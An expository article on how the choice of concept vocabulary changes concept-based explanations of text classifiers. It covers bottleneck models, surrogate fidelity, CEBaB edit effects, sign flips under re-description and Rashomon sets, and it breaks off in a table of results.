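# How the choice of concept vocabulary shapes the explanation of a text model

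## Concept vocabularies, concept weights and what they are meant to explain

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as a star rating to a restaurant review or "toxic" to a comment. Most current classifiers are large neural networks, and nobody can tell by looking at a network's parameters why a review got one star. A concept-based explanation describes the classifier in ordinary words. Someone draws up a list of named properties that a text can have, such as "the review praises the food". These properties are called concepts, and the list is the concept vocabulary. They then score texts on each concept and report how much it counts towards the label, as a number called the concept weight.

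*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) presents a collection of restaurant reviews for testing concept-based explanations. One of its one-star reviews begins "Very poor service and food, this is a second try for this restaurant". The collection scores reviews on food, service, ambiance and noise. This review is negative about food and service and doesn't mention the other two, so the explanation for the single star is bad food and bad service. Four concepts that a language model proposed for the same kind of review in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) are customer recommendation, value for money, menu variety and atmosphere. The review's opening words don't mention price, menu or atmosphere, but they imply that the customer does not recommend the restaurant, so under these concepts that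 is the explanation for the single star.

Both accounts fit the review, but the owner can act on the one about food and service and can do very little with the other. The second list also has no entry for food, so it can't show whether the classifier responds to remarks about food. How much does an explanation of this kind depend on the classifier, and how much on whoever wrote the list?

### From a list to a set of weights

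People chose the four concepts in CEBaB. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, started with those four and asked ChatGPT for more. Their system, C3M, uses the original four plus six additions, which are cleanliness, price, location, menu variety, waiting time and waiting area. The researchers dropped ChatGPT's suggestions of parking, Wi-Fi and suitability for children, which at least 93% of the reviews do not mention, but kept cleanliness, which 92% do not mention.

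Text Bottleneck Models, a system by Ludan and colleagues, does not need a list of concepts written by people. It starts with no concepts and searches for texts that its current concepts cannot distinguish. For example, two reviews that both praise the food and the atmosphere get identical concept scores, even if one gives three stars and the other five. The system shows such cases to GPT-4, which proposes a new concept. Here it proposes menu variety, because the three-star reviewer complained of limited choice. The system keeps the concept if it improves the predictions by more than a set threshold, and stops searching after thirty rounds. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, instead asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each label and got between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset.

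Newer systems automate the choice in other ways. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) uses a small language model to keep adding important concepts. *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* (Zheng, Liu and Chen, 2026) predicts only from the similarity between texts and concepts, for tasks with only a few labelled examples. The network in *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) learns its concept dimensions before they are named, which reverses the usual order.

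Each text then needs a score on each concept. In CEBaB, five crowdworkers marked every aspect of every text as positive, negative or unknown. Text Bottleneck Models ask GPT-4 a question about each concept, with a guide to the permitted answers, and convert the answer to +1, −1 or 0. A review that never mentions the menu and one with mixed remarks about it both get 0, so the scores don't distinguish them. A network can also be trained to do the scoring. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained theirs on knee x-rays and bird photographs that people had annotated concept by concept, and their work set the pattern for the text systems.

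Machine scoring works much better for some concepts than for others. Ludan and colleagues had students answer the same concept questions as GPT-4. The median correlation between their answers was 0.81 for the restaurant concepts and only 0.32 for concepts meant to detect fake news. One of the fake-news concepts was about fact checking, but GPT-4 had no outside source to consult. A stronger model alone would not fix this, because the evidence is not in the text. Tan and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with the human labels in CEBaB and found that they matched 69% of the time on ambiance and 79% on service, so the answers are usable but contain many errors.

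A score is hard if it takes one of a few fixed values, such as yes or no, or +1, 0 and −1, and soft if it is graded. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), a study of hate speech and the counter speech that answers it, derives soft scores from a yes-or-no question. The researchers ask a language model whether a given adjective describes a text and, because the answer can differ between runs, record the probability of the answer. Sun and colleagues get soft scores without asking any questions. They convert the text and the concept's wording into vectors, multiply the two to measure their similarity, and then correct the result using the text's label. Soft scores keep distinctions that hard scores lose, but the extra detail may have nothing to do with the concept's name.

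The last step is to fit a simple model to the scores. For an output with two possible values the usual choice is logistic regression:

p(y = 1 | x) = sigmoid(w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + … + wₖcₖ(x) + b)

Here x is the text, cⱼ(x) is its score on concept j, wⱼ is that concept's weight and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. For star ratings, linear regression uses the same formula without the sigmoid.

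Suppose, with invented numbers, that y = 1 means a favourable rating, food has a weight of 1.5, service has a weight of 1.0, and the constant is 0.2. The review that complains of poor service and food scores −1 on both, so the sum is −2.3 and the probability of a favourable rating is about 0.09. If only the food score changes, to +1, the sum rises by 3 to 0.7, and the probability rises to about 0.67.

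A concept's weight is the same for every text in the collection. Its contribution in a single text is its weight times its score, and Tan and colleagues display this product for individual reviews. Noise may have a large weight and still contribute nothing to the prediction for a review that never mentions it. Weights can be compared only if the scores are on a common scale. If food scores are recoded from the range −1 to +1 to the range 0 to 1, the weight of food doubles, but every prediction stays the same because the constant absorbs the difference.

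### What the weights are about

In the formula, y can be either the true label or the output of an existing model, and the same weights mean different things in the two cases. People often confuse the two, partly because the arithmetic is the same.

If y is the true label and the formula itself makes the prediction, the result is a concept bottleneck model. Koh and colleagues write it as f(g(x)), where g turns the input into concept scores and f turns the scores into a prediction. The input affects the output only through these scores. The weights describe how the classifier combines its scores because they are part of it. Text Bottleneck Models, C3M and Concept Bottleneck LLMs are all models of this kind. Such models can predict well. On CEBaB's five-star scale, Text Bottleneck Models had a mean squared error of 0.37, compared with 0.57 for BERT, a 2018 language model that Ludan and colleagues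 trained on the same task. GPT-4, with up to ten examples in its prompt, had an error of 0.27.

A bottleneck model with a different vocabulary is a different classifier. Ludan and colleagues ran their system five times on CEBaB under the same starting conditions. The resulting concept lists overlapped but were not identical, and the errors were 0.43, 0.48, 0.29, 0.36 and 0.48. If service has a large weight in one of these five predictors and a small weight in another, the weights don't conflict, because each set describes its own model.

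Now let y be the output of an existing predictor, such as a BERT model that rates reviews. The formula becomes a surrogate, a simple imitation fitted from outside. It is judged by its fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the predictor's outputs. *ExplainReduce* (2025), which condenses many local explanations into a few, computes fidelity as the average loss between surrogate and predictor, so lower is better. Fidelity is separate from accuracy on the true labels, and a surrogate that reproduces all of a predictor's mistakes is still faithful. In *MCCE*, Gao and Chen (2024) fit a linear model on concepts to a black box's output, and note that the same model can serve as a predictor if it is trained on true labels instead. *Learning to Explain* (2025) draws the same distinction for explanations by typical example sentences, separating classifiers that are interpretable by design from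 surrogates for an existing language model.

Two concept vocabularies can describe the same predictor only when the explanations are made after the fact, as with surrogates. For example, one surrogate for a BERT model might use food, service, ambiance and noise, while another uses recommendation, value, menu and atmosphere. Both sets of weights are claims about the same BERT model, so we can ask whether they are compatible and which is better.

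However, a surrogate's concepts may have no role in the predictor. Ranjbar and colleagues point out that in after-the-fact methods generally, a concept can be a meaningful description even if the prediction doesn't depend on it. High fidelity is also easy to achieve if the surrogate is complicated enough. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, therefore argue for a plain linear surrogate, since a complex one improves apparent faithfulness by making the explanation harder to understand, and nobody had been measuring that effect.

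Other analysts want to learn about the texts rather than about either kind of model. They fit weights to human star ratings to find out what matters to diners, or use weights to find out what is wrong with a dataset. Ludan and colleagues found evidence of such problems in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Their system adopted concepts that concern only one sentence of the pair. One sentence cannot determine how the two relate, so these concepts help only because of known biases in the dataset.

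It is easy to mistake a concept's weight in a model for its causal effect in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of a bottleneck model for arthritis, which may use swelling as a concept because the two often occur together. Correcting a wrong swelling score may well improve the model's prediction, but making a knee swell would not cause arthritis.

### CEBaB and the edit effect

The easiest way to check a claim about what a predictor responds to is to change one concept in a text and see how the output changes. Ordinary collections of reviews do not allow this, because a diner does not review the same meal twice. Abraham and colleagues therefore paid crowdworkers to write new versions of 2,299 original reviews from the booking site OpenTable, each as the same diner might have written it if one aspect of the visit had gone differently. The originals and new versions total 15,089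 texts.

In the paper's toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets four stars. The rating drops to two if the lobster is terrible and to three if the lobster isn't mentioned, and it rises to five if the waiter is friendly. Five crowdworkers judged the aspects of each text in the collection, and five gave it an overall rating.

For 99% of the edits, a majority of these judges agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value. It is harder to guarantee that nothing else changed. On a scale where 0 means an untouched text, the distribution of edit sizes has peaks at 0.28 and 0.77, so many edits were heavy rewrites.

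The edit effect is the change in the predictor's output between the two versions:

edit effect = N(x′) − N(x)

N is the predictor, x the original text and x′ the text with one concept changed. Abraham and colleagues call this the individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE. Their strict definition averages over all the reviews that the diner might have written after the altered visit, but in practice they use a single human edit in place of that average. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) later used the same idea to check language models' accounts of their own answers, comparing each concept's effect on the answer with how often the model's explanations mention it. The study assumes that each concept can change without the others, which the human editors in CEBaB tried to ensure in their edits.

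CEBaB has human ratings for the edited texts too, so changes in people's ratings can be compared with changes in a predictor's. The table gives the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive, for the human raters and for a BERT model that Abraham and colleagues trained on the reviews.

| Aspect | Human raters | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
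| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider BERT's figures and the human ones well aligned, which is true for food and noise. For service, however, BERT's rating changes almost 1.5 times as much as the human one. Using BERT's figures to describe diners would therefore overstate the effect of rude service, and the opposite substitution would miss this quirk of BERT's.

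Edit effects also provide a way to grade explanations. An explanation method predicts the effect of each edit, and its error (the ICaCE-Error) is the average distance between the predicted effect and the real one. Abraham and colleagues measure that distance by the direction of the change, by its size, and by both. This is a harder test than fidelity on unedited reviews, where good food and good service tend to occur together, so a surrogate can attribute the influence of one to the other. Most of the methods they tried did worse than a simple baseline.

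Gao and Chen work out what the test means for concept weights. Suppose that the predictor's output, before the sigmoid, is a weighted sum of the scores on a complete list of concepts, and that one concept has the true weight β. Changing that concept's score from c to c′ then moves the output by exactly (c′ − c) × β, and a surrogate's error on such edits depends only on how far its weight is from β. With the invented weight of 1.5 for food, an edit from −1 to +1 should move the output by 3. If real edits move it by 1, the weight misstates food's effect in that predictor, however well the surrogate matches the predictor on ordinary reviews. Gao and Chen think the weighted-sum assumption often holds approximately, but they admit that a complete list of concepts is rarely available.

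## How a change of vocabulary rewrites the weights of one predictor

The edit effect of better service depends on the predictor and on the text. The weight of service in a surrogate also depends on which other concepts are on the list. Replacing one of those concepts with another can turn the weight of service from positive to negative without changing the surrogate's output for any review. This follows from linear algebra and is not a defect in the method. The same algebra helps distinguish harmless differences between two explanations from real conflicts.

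### The surrogate as a projection

Suppose an analyst has a predictor's ratings for 1,000 reviews, arranged in a column y. The reviews' concept scores form a table C, with a row for each review and a column for each concept, plus a column of ones for the constant term. A linear surrogate can only output weighted sums of the columns of C.

We can picture y as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The weighted sums of two concept columns form a flat plane in that space, and further concepts add further dimensions to it. The predictor's ratings normally lie off the plane. Least squares, the usual way to fit a linear surrogate, picks the point on the plane that is closest to them, which mathematicians call the projection of y. The weights are the coordinates of that point. Davidson and MacKinnon (2021) give the formula for them in their econometrics textbook:

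w = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀy

The weights w are chosen so that the errors, y − Cw, have no linear relation with any column of C, which means no reweighting of the listed concepts could reduce the errors further. If the predictor also responds to something outside the list, that influence ends up in the errors or in the weight of a listed concept that tends to occur with it.

A different list usually gives a different plane, and some planes pass closer to the predictor than others. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) tested this on an image classifier by describing the same neurons as weighted sums of concepts from three lists, then checking how well each description predicted the neurons' activity. The correlation was 0.377 with the paper's own list of 8,438 concepts, 0.356 with the 20,000 most common English words, and 0.338 with only the 1,000 class names included in the paper's list.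 The list of common words was more than twice as long as the best list, but it may have lacked the precise terms needed to describe the images. The same geometry applies to text, though the gaps may differ in size.

### Same outputs, different weights

Two lists can also share a plane. This happens if every concept score on the new list is a fixed weighted sum of the old scores, and the old scores can be worked out from the new ones in the same way. In symbols, C′ = CA, where A is a square table of numbers that has an inverse. Putting CA in place of C in the formula gives the new weights:

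w′ = (AᵀCᵀCA)⁻¹AᵀCᵀy = A⁻¹(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀy = A⁻¹w

The new outputs are C′w′ = CAA⁻¹w = Cw, the same as the old ones. The closest point on the plane is still the same point with different coordinates. This is also true of logistic regression, because the set of possible surrogates is the same for both lists, and so is the best one.

Now take an invented predictor that computes 2 × food + 1 × service, with each aspect scored from −1 to +1. An analyst replaces "food" on the list with "overall praise", defined as food plus service. Food is then overall praise minus service, so the predictor's formula becomes

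2 × (overall − service) + 1 × service = 2 × overall − 1 × service

The weight of service was +1 and is now −1. The table confirms that the outputs agree.

| Food | Service | Overall praise | 2 × food + 1 × service | 2 × overall − 1 × service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | 3 | 3 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −3 |

A reader who saw only the second formula might conclude that the predictor punishes good service. It does nothing of the kind.

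Summary concepts such as overall praise appear on some concept lists for text. For restaurant reviews, a language model proposed "customer recommendation", which is close to being one. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, deliberately built a summary concept into a set of 200 artificial job application letters. Their concept "skill coverage" combines individual skills, such as Python programming, that also vary separately across the letters.

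Experimental psychologists have long dealt with a simpler version of the sign flip. In *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models*, Schad, Vasishth and colleagues (2018) simulate response times for ten people in two conditions, with averages of 0.8 and 0.4 seconds. The regression weight is −0.4 if the slower condition is the baseline and +0.4 if the faster one is. The data and the p-value (0.013) are the same in both cases.

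A concept with three possible values gives the analyst more baselines to choose from. Suppose a predictor's average rating is 4.5 stars for reviews that praise the food, 3.5 for those that don't mention it and 2 for those that criticise it. The weight of praise is 1 if the baseline is reviews that don't mention the food, 2.5 if it is reviews that criticise it, and about 1.17 if it is the average of the three groups. All three weights are correct. Schad and colleagues advise researchers to choose the comparison based on the question they want to answer, before they see the results. They also warn that if researchers don't choose, statistical software will use a default that may not suit the question.

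The exact equivalence has two conditions that concept-based explanations often fail to meet. The first is that the new scores must be weighted sums of the old ones. If a language model scores overall praise separately, as +1, 0 or −1, a review that praises the food and doesn't mention service will probably get +1, and so will a review that praises both, although their food and service scores add up to 1 and 2. The overall score is then not a weighted sum of the food and service scores, even if the concepts' names suggest that it is.

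The other condition is that the fitting procedure must not penalize large weights. Many systems, including that of Arnaudo and colleagues, do so to keep explanations short. Suppose a predictor computes food + service. On the original list its weights add up to 2, but on the list with overall praise a single weight of 1 is enough. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values therefore distorts the second surrogate less, so the choice of list affects the predictions as well as the wording of the explanation, which has one concept on the second list and two on the first.

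### What each weight holds fixed

A weight is the change in output when one score rises by a point and the other listed scores stay fixed. With food and service on the list, raising service by a point leaves food unchanged, so the output rises by 1. With overall praise and service on the list, overall praise must stay fixed, so service can rise by a point only if food falls by a point. The output then gains 1 from service and loses 2 from food, for a net change of −1. Both weights are correct for the same predictor because they describe different edits.

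In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes gives the example of two particles on a line, at positions 2 and 3. Two mixtures can replace these positions without losing any information: twice the first position plus the second, and the first position plus twice the second. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes both mixtures, from 7 to 3 and from 8 to 6. Likewise, changing only one mixture requires moving both particles. Changing a single variable in one description generally changes several in the other.

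The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem (*Davidson and MacKinnon Chapter 2*, a set of notes on the geometry of regression) leads to the same reading of the negative weight. It shows that any single weight can be computed by removing from both the concept and the output everything that the other listed concepts can reproduce, then fitting what remains of the output to what remains of the concept. If food and service scores vary equally widely, the part of service that overall praise can't reproduce is half the difference between service and food. When overall praise is also listed, the "service" column therefore acts as a contrast that is high when the service was better than the food. The predictor gives food more weight than service, so this contrast has a negative weight.

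The two lists predict the same change if the analyst updates every score that an edit affects. Suppose an editor turns a rude waiter into a friendly one and leaves the meal alone. Service rises from −1 to +1, and overall praise, which includes service, also rises by two points. The original list predicts a change of 1 × 2 = 2, and the list with overall praise predicts 2 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 2. The two formulas seem to conflict only if someone changes the service score without updating overall praise.

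### How the list frames the answer

Most pairs of lists do not share a plane. A predictor might give one star to a furious review by a customer who waited an hour for cold soup. An analyst with a list of aspects would attribute the rating to bad food and slow service. One with a list of tones, such as angry, sarcastic or calm, would attribute it to anger. One with a list of author traits, such as first-time visitor, regular or hard to please, might attribute it to the writer being hard to please.

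All three surrogates may fit well, because angry reviews tend to be about bad meals and demanding customers write more angry reviews. But they suggest different remedies. The surrogate that uses aspects would lead the owner to look for problems in the kitchen. The one that uses tones would lead a developer to check whether the predictor gives a calm version of the same complaint a better rating. The one that uses author traits suggests correcting for harsh reviewers.

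An explanation that uses one of these lists cannot express what the other two would reveal. Suppose the predictor counts exclamation marks. The aspect list has no entry for punctuation, so the explanation will instead give weight to food and service, to the extent that people with bad meals use more exclamation marks. The reader could not tell from this explanation that the predictor was counting punctuation.

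Arnaudo and colleagues provide an example from real texts, though they explain human reactions rather than an existing predictor. On the forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and give an award to any reply that changes their mind. The researchers had a language model describe the differences between pairs of exchanges, then grouped the descriptions into 29 concepts. Concepts about evidence and cases had stronger positive associations with persuasion than concepts about tone and appeals. A debater who saw only the concepts about tone would get no advice on evidence.

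They also asked a language model for a list of concepts without showing it any exchanges. The 16 concepts it gave predicted persuasion almost as well as the 29. They got 61.3% of held-out pairs right, compared with 62.6% for the 29 and 50% for guessing. But the 16 overlapped so much that they amounted to only about four independent distinctions. Sixteen concepts drawn from the longer list and scored the same way amounted to six or seven, so the number of concepts on a list is a poor guide to how much it can express.

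Someone with a stake in the explanation can also choose a vocabulary that produces the one they want. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could work on tables of personal data. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the input features. In the paper's hypothetical case, a lender worries that its classifier rejected a young applicant because of her age. It keeps the classifier but replaces exact age with "below 50" and "50 and above", and age loses much of its importance in the explanation. In real census data, grouping age into twelve ranges moved it from first to fifth place in one person's explanation without changing the predicted outcome.

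Grouping does not always have such a large effect. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, froze an income classifier and grouped age in six ways for the same 120 people. The SHAP value of age changed by more than the method's random variation in all six versions, while the predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people. The ranking of features barely changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. With LIME, which fits a small linear surrogate around each case, the weight of age changed by more than the method's random variation in only two of the six versions. An analyst who did not compare the changes with LIME's random variation could easily mistake that variation for an effect of the vocabulary.

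Patel also proves that, for the version of SHAP in the experiment, explaining the classifier with grouped ages is equivalent to explaining the original classifier on people whose ages have been rounded. Grouping therefore discards information that the classifier had been using, as well as changing the wording.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Two surrogates can disagree even when they use the same vocabulary. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explained an image classifier that recognises scenes, and varied both the output the surrogate imitated and the way the concepts were encoded. When the surrogate imitated the classifier's full set of scores, the top concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building and pillow, with a negative weight for building. When it imitated only the winning class, they were cap, buffet and saucepan. Across all settings, two explanations of the same class typically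 shared only one of their ten most important concepts, or two when the classifier only had to tell indoor from outdoor scenes. Before attributing a disagreement to the vocabulary, a reader should check that both surrogates imitate the same output, in the same way, on the same texts.

The disagreements that remain are of four kinds: re-description, different levels of detail, different things held fixed, and contradiction.

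The food-and-service formula and its version with overall praise are re-descriptions of each other. An analyst can test for this by trying to compute each formula's concept scores from the other's, for edited texts as well as originals. If that works in both directions, the two explanations predict the same output for every text, and the choice between them depends only on which is easier to use. In the restaurant example, food and service are much easier to use, because an owner can improve the service but can hardly do so while keeping overall praise constant.

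**Different levels of detail.** Suppose overall praise is the only concept on the list. If food and service scores vary equally widely, overall praise has a weight of 1.5 in the surrogate for our predictor. But one more point of overall praise raises the output by 2 if it comes from the food and by 1 if it comes from the service, so 1.5 is wrong for both edits. We can work out the coarse explanation from the detailed one, but not the reverse.

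Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, discuss a medical case with the same structure. Total cholesterol is the sum of HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it. In their invented figures, a patient with medium total cholesterol has a 10% risk of heart disease if HDL is the high part and an 80% risk if LDL is. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect on risk. More or cleaner data would not resolve this because, as *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* points out, the ambiguity remains even without confounding or random error. It disappears if the parts have equal effects, in which case the coarse concept is enough.

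A coarse concept can also hide opposite effects. Hwang and colleagues found that merging White and Asian people, or White and Black people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing. Similarly, if a toxicity classifier gives higher scores to comments that mention Islam and lower scores to comments that mention Christianity, the single concept "mentions a religion" may get a weight near zero.

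A concept's weight can also change because the other concepts on the list, which are held fixed, are different. If the list also includes food, the weight of service measures how the prediction differs with service among reviews that agree about the food. If the list instead includes "the customer would return", the comparison is among reviews that agree about returning. This second weight may be small even if the predictor responds strongly to service, because the intention to return already carries much of the same information. The sign flip is an example of both this kind of change and re-description, since the two can overlap.

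*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives an example with images. The researchers used the language model GPT-3 to generate their concept list a second time, then retrained their system. Accuracy barely changed (71.89% against 71.95%). For one picture, "wipes" and "toiletries" were important concepts both times but contributed different amounts. This is only suggestive, because each list was used in a separately trained model.

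Some methods remove the other concepts instead of holding them fixed. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for the smallest sets of concepts that keep an image classifier's prediction unchanged when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone is enough. One picture can have hundreds or even thousands of such sets, all from a single vocabulary. The same could happen with text. If a predictor gives one star whenever the food or the service is bad, then for a review that complains of both, bad food and bad service are each a sufficient explanation on their own.

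Two explanations contradict each other if they predict different outputs for the same edited text. At least one must then be wrong, and a good fit on ordinary reviews isn't enough to tell which.

A hypothetical predictor outputs "favourable" if a review's verdict on the food is good and "unfavourable" if it is bad, and it uses nothing else in the review. In a collection of 1,000 reviews, the verdicts on food and service agree in 950. An explanation that mentions only service ("favourable if the service is good") therefore matches the predictor's output on 95% of the reviews. Most people would consider that an excellent surrogate.

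Suppose an editor changes one aspect at a time. If the verdict on the food changes from good to bad and the service stays good, the predictor's output changes, but the service explanation predicts no change. If only the service changes, the explanation predicts a change, but the output stays the same. The explanation is wrong about every edit that changes one aspect alone, and right only about edits that change both in the same direction.

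A false explanation can even have higher fidelity than the true one. Suppose the model that scores the concepts gets the food wrong in 10% of reviews and always gets the service right. The true explanation, computed from these food scores, then matches 90% of the outputs, while the false one still matches 95%. A 10% error rate is a reasonable assumption, since ChatGPT's scores for CEBaB differed from the human labels more often than that on both service and ambiance.

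If the two verdicts agreed in all 1,000 reviews, their columns of scores would be identical. The lists "food" and "service" would then span the same plane, and a check on unedited reviews alone would classify the two explanations as re-descriptions. Spirtes gives the example of having a heart and having a kidney, which are different properties even if the same animals have both. Overall praise equals food plus service by definition, in every possible text, whereas the food and service verdicts coincide only in the texts that happen to be in the collection, and a single edit can make them differ.

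In CEBaB, BERT's average rating rose by more than a star when editors made only the description of the food in a restaurant review more positive, and also when they did so only for the service. Explaining BERT's ratings by food alone or by service alone would therefore be false, no matter how many of its ratings of unedited reviews the explanation reproduced.

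## Finding several vocabularies with nearly equal accuracy

In the example of the 1,000 reviews, an explanation that mentions only service matches 95% of the predictor's outputs, even though the predictor uses only food. An analyst who tried service first might stop there. To find out whether other vocabularies fit equally well, the analyst has to search for them, using a rule for what counts as an equal fit.

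### The Rashomon set

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often predict the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, work with a precise version of the idea. The analyst chooses a class of models, a reference model and a small tolerance ε. The Rashomon set consists of every model f in the class that satisfies

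expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of the reference model + ε

The loss measures error. The reference model can be the best one found so far or a rule already in use, such as a hospital's flowchart for judging how serious an injury is.

If the loss measures errors on the true star ratings, the set contains rival predictors. If the loss measures distance from an existing predictor's ratings, the set contains rival surrogates for that predictor, with nearly equal fidelity.

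The choice of model class also limits which vocabularies can be compared. Linear models on food, service, ambiance and noise can have different weights, but they all use the same vocabulary. To compare vocabularies, an analyst can pool the concepts from all of them. A surrogate that uses only some of these concepts is then a model on the pooled list with a weight of zero for the rest.

In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapt the definition to concept bottleneck models, which score concepts as well as predict a label. Their loss is the label error plus λ times the concept error, where λ sets their relative importance. A model that predicts labels well but scores concepts badly can therefore fall outside the set.

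Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) review 80 papers in *Systemizing Multiplicity* and argue that much of the research defines multiplicity too narrowly, because it fixes the dataset or the class of models and compares models by loss alone. They put two models in the same Rashomon set only if they are close on every performance measure the analyst names. For surrogates, the analyst could name error on edited texts as well as fidelity on ordinary ones, which would exclude the explanation by service.

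Ganesh and colleagues also classify developers' choices as intentional, conventional or arbitrary, and note that most are a mixture. An analyst who includes service as a concept because a restaurant owner can improve it is making an intentional choice. Using CEBaB's four aspects because they come with the data is a conventional choice. If a language model writes the list of concepts, the choice of random seed is arbitrary.

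### A range of importance

With many good models to choose from, a single figure for the importance of food describes only one of them. Fisher and colleagues report a range instead. They start with the reliance of one model on one input:

model reliance = expected loss with the input scrambled ÷ expected loss without scrambling

Scrambling gives each text the score of another text picked at random. The scores keep their overall distribution but no longer carry information about the output. A reliance of 1 means the model does no worse without that information, and 2 means its loss doubles. Model class reliance is the interval from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set.

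In an invented collection of reviews, half get a favourable output. The verdict on the food matches the output in 90% of the reviews, and so does the verdict on the service. Scrambling the food verdicts raises the error of the rule "favourable if the food is good" from 10% to 50%, so its reliance on food is 5. The rule "favourable if the service is good" does not use food, so its reliance on food is 1. Because the two rules have the same loss, the range for food runs at least from 1 to 5, and this evidence cannot settle how much food matters.

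If the highest reliance on a concept among the good models in a class is low, the analyst can drop the concept with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest reliance is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the concept, regardless of how the analyst fitted the models.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) show how much reliance can vary in practice in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. They trained models of different types to predict loan defaults from credit records. The table gives the accuracy of four of these models and their reliance on three inputs.

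| Model | Test accuracy | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Revolving credit burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Revolving credit burden is by far the most important of the three inputs for logistic regression, but the additive model doesn't rely on it. The two models' accuracies differ by less than a percentage point. A bank that trained only one of them could easily draw the wrong conclusion about what predicts default.

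Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, whose formula is secret. They fitted flexible models to imitate the scores and calculated how much a good imitation could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one good imitation in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

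An analyst could do the same with the outputs of a text predictor and a pool of concepts. Fisher and colleagues give a procedure for linear models, and most surrogates are linear. But their database already had columns for race and sex, while with text someone has to think of the concepts first.

### Two searches that start from the data

In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) built a task for which they knew all the right answers. It has 1,200 points on a plane, in six clusters that form a hexagon. A concept is a straight line that separates some of the clusters from the rest, and there are 15 such concepts. A classifier needs at least three concepts to get the labels right, and exactly seven combinations work.

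Their method draws many bottleneck models, favouring those that are more probable given the data, and discards any that are not accurate enough. It then selects 20 for a human expert to look at, chosen to be as different as possible. Greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the model least like those already chosen, recovered six of the seven combinations when Brown and colleagues measured the difference between models by Euclidean distance or by how often their concepts disagreed. It recovered only one when they used cosine similarity. K-means clustering, which groups the models and takes the one nearest the centre of each group, also recovered only one.

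Brown and colleagues suspect that the centre of a group often lies between two valid concepts and matches neither. An analyst who had used only k-means would have found one valid explanation and missed the other six. A search that finds no alternatives is therefore weak evidence that there are none. However, k-means was better at finding individual concepts. It found 11 of the 15, while the greedy method found nine.

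The expert can also keep one concept and ask for others that complete it. In the hexagon task, all the methods then found both valid completions. In the task using hospital measurements, the label was whether at least two of five vital signs had crossed a danger threshold. The search for individual concepts found four of the five but missed blood pressure.

Those models learn their concepts from numbers, so the concepts have no names until an expert recognises them. Feng, Zhang and colleagues start from named concepts and train several image classifiers at once, with a penalty for resembling one another. They call the result a Rashomon slice. For M models the training minimises

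max L_Y + λ · max L_C − (α/M) · (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_M)

L_Y is a model's error on the label, and L_C is its error on the concepts. Each maximum is over all the models, so training concentrates on whichever model has the largest error, and a model can't become different just by becoming inaccurate. D is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a model's concept scores and those of the other models for the same picture. The constant α sets how much weight difference gets in training. To save memory, the models share one large, frozen image network, and each has its own small trainable parts.

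The experiments used ten models and a tolerance of 0.03, or roughly 1.5 percentage points each for label and concept accuracy. Feng, Zhang and colleagues listed the ten most important concepts for each model and counted the distinct concepts across all the lists. They compared the slice with models trained separately from random starting points, counting only models within the tolerance.

| Image collection | Random starts | Rashomon slice |
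|---|---|---|
| Animals (AwA2) | 43 | 59 |
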